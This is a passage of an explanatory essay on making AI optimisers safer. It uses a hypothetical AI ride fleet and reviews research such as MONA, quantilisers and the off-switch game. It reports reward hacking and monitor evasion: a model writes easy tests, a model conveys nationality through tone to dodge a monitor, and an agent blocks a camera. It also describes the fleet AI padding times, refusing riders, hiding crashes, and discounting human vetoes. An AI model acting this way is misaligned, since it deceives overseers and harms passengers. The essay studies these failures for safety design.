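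Adding a term to the objective can fail too. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (2023), Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo trained a program to control the lights where two one-way roads cross in a traffic simulator. They rewarded it for keeping stops low, as a proxy for low emissions. It learned never to change the lights, so cars on one road never stopped and cars on the other waited forever. Another program, trained on an equally weighted sum of stops and waiting times, could still end up with almost no stops and very long waits.

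### Making safety and access constraints

A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score. The company could keep its formula but forbid plans that crash too often or refuse too many people:

$$\max_{p \in P} R(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(p) \le 0.5 \ \text{ and } \ F_d(p) \le 0.02 \text{ in every district } d$$

Here $K(p)$ is the number of crashes per million km under plan $p$, according to hospitals and insurers, and $F_d(p)$ is the share of requests that the fleet refuses in district $d$. Plans B and C each refuse 10 per cent of requests, so they break the refusal limit in at least one district. Plan A meets both limits and has the highest score of the plans that remain. The penalty of one point for each per cent of refusals left plan C in the lead because 26 points outweighed it, but no score can make up for breaking a constraint. Parking every car would meet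 the crash limit but break the refusal limit, because the fleet would refuse every request.

The AI will raise its score in any way the limits allow. Plan A causes 0.4 crashes per million km. If faster driving raised that to 0.5 and cut the mean delay by a minute, the score would rise by half a point, and a fleet that drives 100 million km a year would have ten more crashes each year. The limits can also conflict. In a snowstorm there may be no plan that meets both, so the company has to decide beforehand which one to relax.

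Constraints can leave out something important, just as a reward can. Suppose the AI drives as in plan A and refuses nobody, but obstructs its rivals until it has 90 per cent of the market. That plan meets both limits and scores 20.

It also matters whether a constraint applies on average or at every moment. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that training methods that limit safety violations only on average still let cars enter unsafe states too often. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, argue that neither weighted rewards nor methods that build the constraints into the training objective guarantee that a car obeys its constraints at all times. Their method instead removes forbidden actions from the options that the learning program compares.

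*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains that putting a crash penalty in the reward also makes learning difficult. Suppose ordinary manoeuvres score between −1 and 1, and one manoeuvre in a million ends in an accident. The penalty must then be well over a million, or accidents will hardly affect the average score. But a car that practises 100,000 manoeuvres has about a 90 per cent chance of never having an accident, so it usually learns nothing from the penalty. If an accident happens, the penalty outweighs everything else in that round of training. The researchers therefore divide the driving between two programs. One learns what the car should try to do, such as overtake or give way, and the other, which does not learn, plans the car's path within hard safety limits.

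The same researchers, writing for the driving-technology company Mobileye, turned those limits into a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
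4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

They then turn the rules into formulas. For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, might accelerate by up to $a$ in the meantime, and then brakes by at least $b$. The front car brakes by at most $B$. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ metres per second squared. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

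When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each of these dangerous episodes starts from a gap that was just long enough, so the rear car cannot hit the front car during that episode or any later one. This holds whatever the learned part of the system outputs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

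The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $B$ or drives backwards. Engineers could assume a very large $B$, but the car would then have to keep as much distance as if every vehicle ahead were standing still. The gap in the example would grow to 65 metres, which would impede traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. They also accept that no rule can prevent every accident, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if another car swerves into it.

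Rules of this kind strongly protect against dangerous steering in the fleet. They do not cover false bookings or misleading letters to the mayor, and nobody has a formula for those equivalent to the one for braking.

### Keeping the objectives separate

Adding objectives into a single score can rule out some good compromises. Suppose one plan serves the city centre at a level of 10 and the suburbs at 0, another does the reverse, and a third serves both at 4. With equal weights, the lopsided plans score 5 and the balanced plan scores 4. Unequal weights raise one lopsided plan's score above 5, so the balanced plan never wins. It would win if the company chose the plan that gave the worse-served area the most service.

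A single reward number cannot represent some strict orders of priority, such as one that puts safety first and considers speed only to break ties. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use this limitation in *Scalar reward is not enough* to argue that AI systems should keep several objectives separate. They give the example of a self-driving car that must weigh travel time and energy against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. The engineers who build the car are probably not experts in ethics or law, so someone else should choose the balance, and that person needs to see the options.

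In their scheme, the AI works out the best policy for each of many possible trade-offs, and an overseer chooses one. People review the results at regular intervals and after incidents. If they dislike the balance, they can often switch to another policy without retraining the AI. If they discover a missing objective, developers may have to change the system itself. For the fleet, this would make it easier to see that plan B achieves shorter delays through more refusals, but only if someone had listed refusals as an objective. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman AI might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

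Korecki and colleagues tried setting the balance by vote. They trained one traffic-light network to reduce stops and another to reduce waiting, then let approaching drivers vote every five seconds on how much each goal should count. The lights served both roads reasonably well, but stops and waits were each higher than under the network trained to reduce them. In light traffic, a single reward that multiplied the two measures together did better on both. The experiment covered one simulated crossing, and only drivers voted. If riders voted on a fleet's priorities, pedestrians and taxi drivers would likewise have no say.

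### Searching less hard

With all of these changes, the AI still chooses the best-scoring plan it is allowed to choose. In 2015, Taylor proposed a milder optimiser, the *quantiliser*, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) lists among the methods for avoiding over-optimisation. A quantiliser starts with a set of ordinary plans, such as those experienced dispatchers might suggest, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

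Suppose the stock contains a million plans, one of which is a disaster that happens to score very well. An optimiser will certainly choose the disaster if it has the highest score. A quantiliser that picks from the best 1 per cent has 10,000 plans to choose from, so it picks the disaster at most once in 10,000 times. In general,

$$\text{chance of choosing a disaster} \le \frac{\text{share of disasters among ordinary plans}}{\text{share of plans the quantiliser picks from}}$$

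This limit holds even if the company doesn't recognise the disaster, as long as it is right that disasters are rare among ordinary plans. A quantiliser that picks from the best 1 per cent can multiply a plan's probability by at most 100, whereas the weaker penalty on the imitator let plan C's odds relative to plan A grow by a factor of about 30 million.

The protection is weak against common bad habits. If one in 100 ordinary plans involves padding arrival times, every plan in the best 1 per cent could do so. If one in 1,000 involves hiding crashes, up to one in ten of the best plans could. Small risks also add up. An AI that chooses a new plan each day, with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each time, has about a 3.6 per cent chance of at least one disaster in a year.

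The company also gives up inventive plans that no dispatcher would have suggested, some of them very good. Its managers may be tempted to pick from the best 0.01 per cent instead, which would raise the limit in the original example from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

### Shortening the horizon

With a discount factor of 0, the AI gained nothing from lowering its risk of shutdown. But an AI that ignores the future may also let the batteries run flat. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, try to avoid this with a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. A MONA agent in situation $s$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

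$$r(s,a) + A(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what happens next. Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces $A$ with the rewards that later steps actually bring, so it can strengthen an action for reasons that no person understands.

Suppose the fleet's AI books 500 rides with a rival on Monday, cancels them on Friday and gains market share the next month. Ordinary training would make the AI more likely to repeat the bookings because of the later gain. Under MONA, a manager would rate the bookings on the Monday they were made. If she saw no good reason for them, the later gain would not make the AI more likely to repeat them.

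Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for the correctness of its tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. MONA kept the same rewards but removed the model's incentive to make its own later work easier. The model then earned less reward but wrote better programs.

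The next task was to review invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped triggering the monitor but still conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model did about as well as was possible without using nationality.

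In the last setting, a simple grid world, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the task when a block went in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped.

Whether the method works depends on where approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on results, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish each case. The agent learned to influence the copy's decision through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the loans again. The fleet's manager would therefore have to judge whether a plan looked sensible, rather than approve whatever had raised market share last month.

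MONA does not stop cheating that takes only one step. If a step is a whole trip, the AI can quote a padded travel time and then arrive "early" in the same step. The company could treat each quotation as a separate step, but someone would then have to rate millions of them or build a program to do so. A short-sighted AI would also ignore the risk of losing its licence next year, so the overseer would have to withhold approval from illegal plans that bring immediate benefits.

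MONA also reduces performance, because an overseer may not approve a good action whose value isn't yet clear. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players until its value became clear. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025, 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

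### Leaving the AI unsure of its goal

An AI might also accept correction because it doesn't know exactly what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explored this idea in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the fleet's AI is deciding whether to move its night cars from a quiet district to the airport. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the move would help people, which is worth +10, and a 20 per cent chance that it would strand hospital workers, which is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. Moving the cars without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the AI instead proposes the move to a manager who knows the district and will veto the move only if it would strand the workers, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. The AI therefore does better by its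 own standard if it leaves the manager's veto in place.

If $q$ is the probability that the move is good, and acting is better than doing nothing, the veto adds

$$10q - [10q - 20(1-q)] = 20(1-q)$$

This is 4 points when the AI is 80 per cent sure, 0.2 when it is 99 per cent sure, and zero when it is certain. An AI that is certain expects the manager either to agree, which changes nothing, or to make a mistake.

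Even a small rate of human error matters once the AI is confident. If the manager makes the wrong decision one time in 20, the AI in the example does better without her when it is more than about 97 per cent sure. If it is 80 per cent sure, it does better without her only when she is wrong more than a third of the time.

An AI that simply maximises the fleet's formula may be unsure what a plan will do, but it is certain that a higher score is better, so a manager who vetoes plan C only lowers its score. For the off-switch argument to apply, the company would have to build an AI that treats the formula as evidence of what people want. That AI could still draw the wrong conclusion. If its managers approved 1,000 padded arrival times without noticing, it might become confident that they liked padding. It would then see little value in a veto, even though people would need one to correct its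 mistake.

Asking also takes time. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The AI could ask a person what to do, or shut down safely if it couldn't reach anyone. But if the parrot flew straight at the production line, the AI would have to act at once and report its decision for review. The fleet's AI could likewise wait for an answer about night cars, but not about a child running into the road.

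### Checking the policy in a simulator

The company could also keep the AI away from the city until people have seen what it does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who gave the example of cars that empty themselves and drive off, base their account of safe learning on this idea. They call a learner *strategic* if it changes the world while it is still searching for a higher score, and *agnostic* if it does not. A fleet that keeps learning from live passengers is strategic because each policy it tries changes how people behave, while a program that learns from recordings of past trips is agnostic because nothing it tries can change the recordings.

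Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that learning from a fixed set of data is never strategic. The learner's answers don't affect which examples it sees, so if the examples start out acceptable, they remain so whatever it learns. The theorem covers only training, and the finished system can still do great harm. They set such harm aside as not specific to AI, as they do with job losses among professional drivers. The theorem also covers less of the field than it did in 2020, because developers now commonly train language models with rewards after training them on text.

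For reinforcement learning, they recommend training in a simulator and having people inspect a random sample of simulated runs before release. Suppose the inspectors look at

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

runs and find nothing wrong. A policy that misbehaves in more than a share $\delta$ of its runs has at most a chance $\nu$ of passing this inspection. To rule out misbehaviour in more than one run in 1,000, with a 5 per cent chance of error, the inspectors need about 3,000 runs. To rule it out in more than one run in a million, they need about three million. At ten minutes a run, that would take one person roughly 280 working years.

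The guarantee depends on the inspectors recognising a bad run. They would notice cars driving around empty but might miss padding, because a recording would show a car arriving on time and a contented passenger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect this assumption to hold only in narrow applications, and leave open what to do when it fails.

The guarantee also covers only the simulated city. In their 2017 paper, the same researchers argued that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. A simulator might predict one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly and still be wrong about the next policy's. This could happen if the new policy sometimes makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and the simulator doesn't model their confusion.

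Road tests cannot easily show that a self-driving car is much safer than a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving. To demonstrate a rate 1,000 times lower, a company would need about 30 billion miles of tests, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

The managers could still adopt the most practical part of the proposal, which is to release a fixed policy and do all further learning offline. They could no longer adapt the AI to passengers every night, but each version would have to pass an inspection before it affected anyone. To expose plan C, the simulator would also have to include rivals and officials.

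### Splitting the work and adding an adviser

If the company uses separate systems for bookings, payments and letters to officials, and leaves the crash record to people who do not report to the fleet's managers, no single system can carry out plan C. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar ways to make agents less dangerous: restricting a system's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, and shortening the period over which it plans.

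Splitting the work among separate systems does little to prevent plan B, because a program that only assigns cars can still refuse awkward passengers. Separate systems can also end up acting together, as the pricing programs and OpenAI's agents did.

Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful about what they call a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The fleet's managers could ask it how likely a proposed action was to injure someone or mislead an inspector, then block any action whose probability of harm exceeded a limit.

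The limit on the probability that an action is harmful would have to be very strict. If the fleet's AI takes a million actions a day, a limit of one in a million still allows an average of up to one harmful action a day.

Predictions can influence events even if the system making them has no goal. If the adviser predicts that few people in a district will want rides, the company may send fewer cars there, and then few people will ride. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the adviser does not exist or has no influence. They expect a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has one best solution, the correct probabilities. By contrast, they expect agents to become more dangerous as they become more capable.

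This was only a research plan, so the hope is still largely untested. The managers would also have to tell the adviser which harms to look for, and they could leave out the same things they left out of the formula. If the fleet's AI kept proposing plans until one passed, the plan that passed might be one whose risks the adviser had underestimated. Even so, the adviser gains nothing from market share, which makes it a better judge of plan C than the AI that proposed it.

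### Patching faults as they appear

People who run software companies may find all this excessive, since every complicated product has faults and engineers fix them as users report them. If the fleet refuses passengers, those passengers will complain, and the company can add a rule. Early versions of the AI will probably cheat in ways that are easy to spot, so the company will learn what its formula omits while mistakes still do little harm.

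There are good reasons to patch flaws as they appear. Waymo has corrected its cars' software this way, and researchers have patched their reward functions for years. Farquhar and colleagues thought in 2025 that developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. Vamplew and colleagues' proposed review scheme also depends on learning from failures, and keeping the objectives separate helps reviewers see which trade-off went wrong.

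A common reply is that patching has worked because programmers could always change a program after it misbehaved, and the program couldn't counter the change. A more capable AI that planned ahead could expect its managers to intervene and prepare for it. Programmers may also see a fault without knowing how to remove its cause. For decades, researchers have watched programs exploit flaws in their rewards, and a patch usually blocks one trick but still lets the program earn reward by finding another.

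Patching also leaves behind the faults that people can't see. Suppose a fleet's AI has 100 harmful faults and people can see 90 of them. Once the company fixes those 90, complaints stop, but the 10 unseen faults remain, so the lack of complaints would be poor evidence that the AI was safe.

The problem gets worse if engineers train the AI against the detector that found its faults. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts emailing malicious software, and a scanner catches it. Further training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Something similar happened in the loan experiment, where the model never mentioned nationality but kept using it.

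The objection is right about the fleet's plan B, because refused passengers would report it. It is mostly wrong about plan C, because that plan hides the evidence. The sudden failures that Pan and colleagues found in simulated traffic are another reason for caution. Early failures are most useful if the company looks for the incentive behind each one and can still stop the fleet when it finds a problem it cannot fix.

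### A checklist for an owner or regulator

Before one AI runs a fleet, its owner or a regulator could check the following:

1. Write down the whole formula. For each measure, list the ways in which it could improve while the service got worse, and see whether the formula ranks a few obviously good and bad months correctly.
2. Take crash and complaint figures from hospitals, insurers and passengers, through channels that the AI cannot edit.
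3. Set limits on danger, refusals and waiting times in each district, and decide which limit gives way when they conflict.
4. List everything the AI can do without a person's approval. Keep payments, crash records and letters to officials off that list.
5. Find out how far ahead the AI counts rewards, and whether its overseers judge plans before or after seeing the results.
6. Test each version in a simulator that includes rivals and inspectors, and do not let the released version go on learning from the public.
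7. Keep at least one method of detecting cheating out of the AI's training.
8. Stop the whole fleet for a day while other transport can still carry its passengers, and find out who objects and what breaks.
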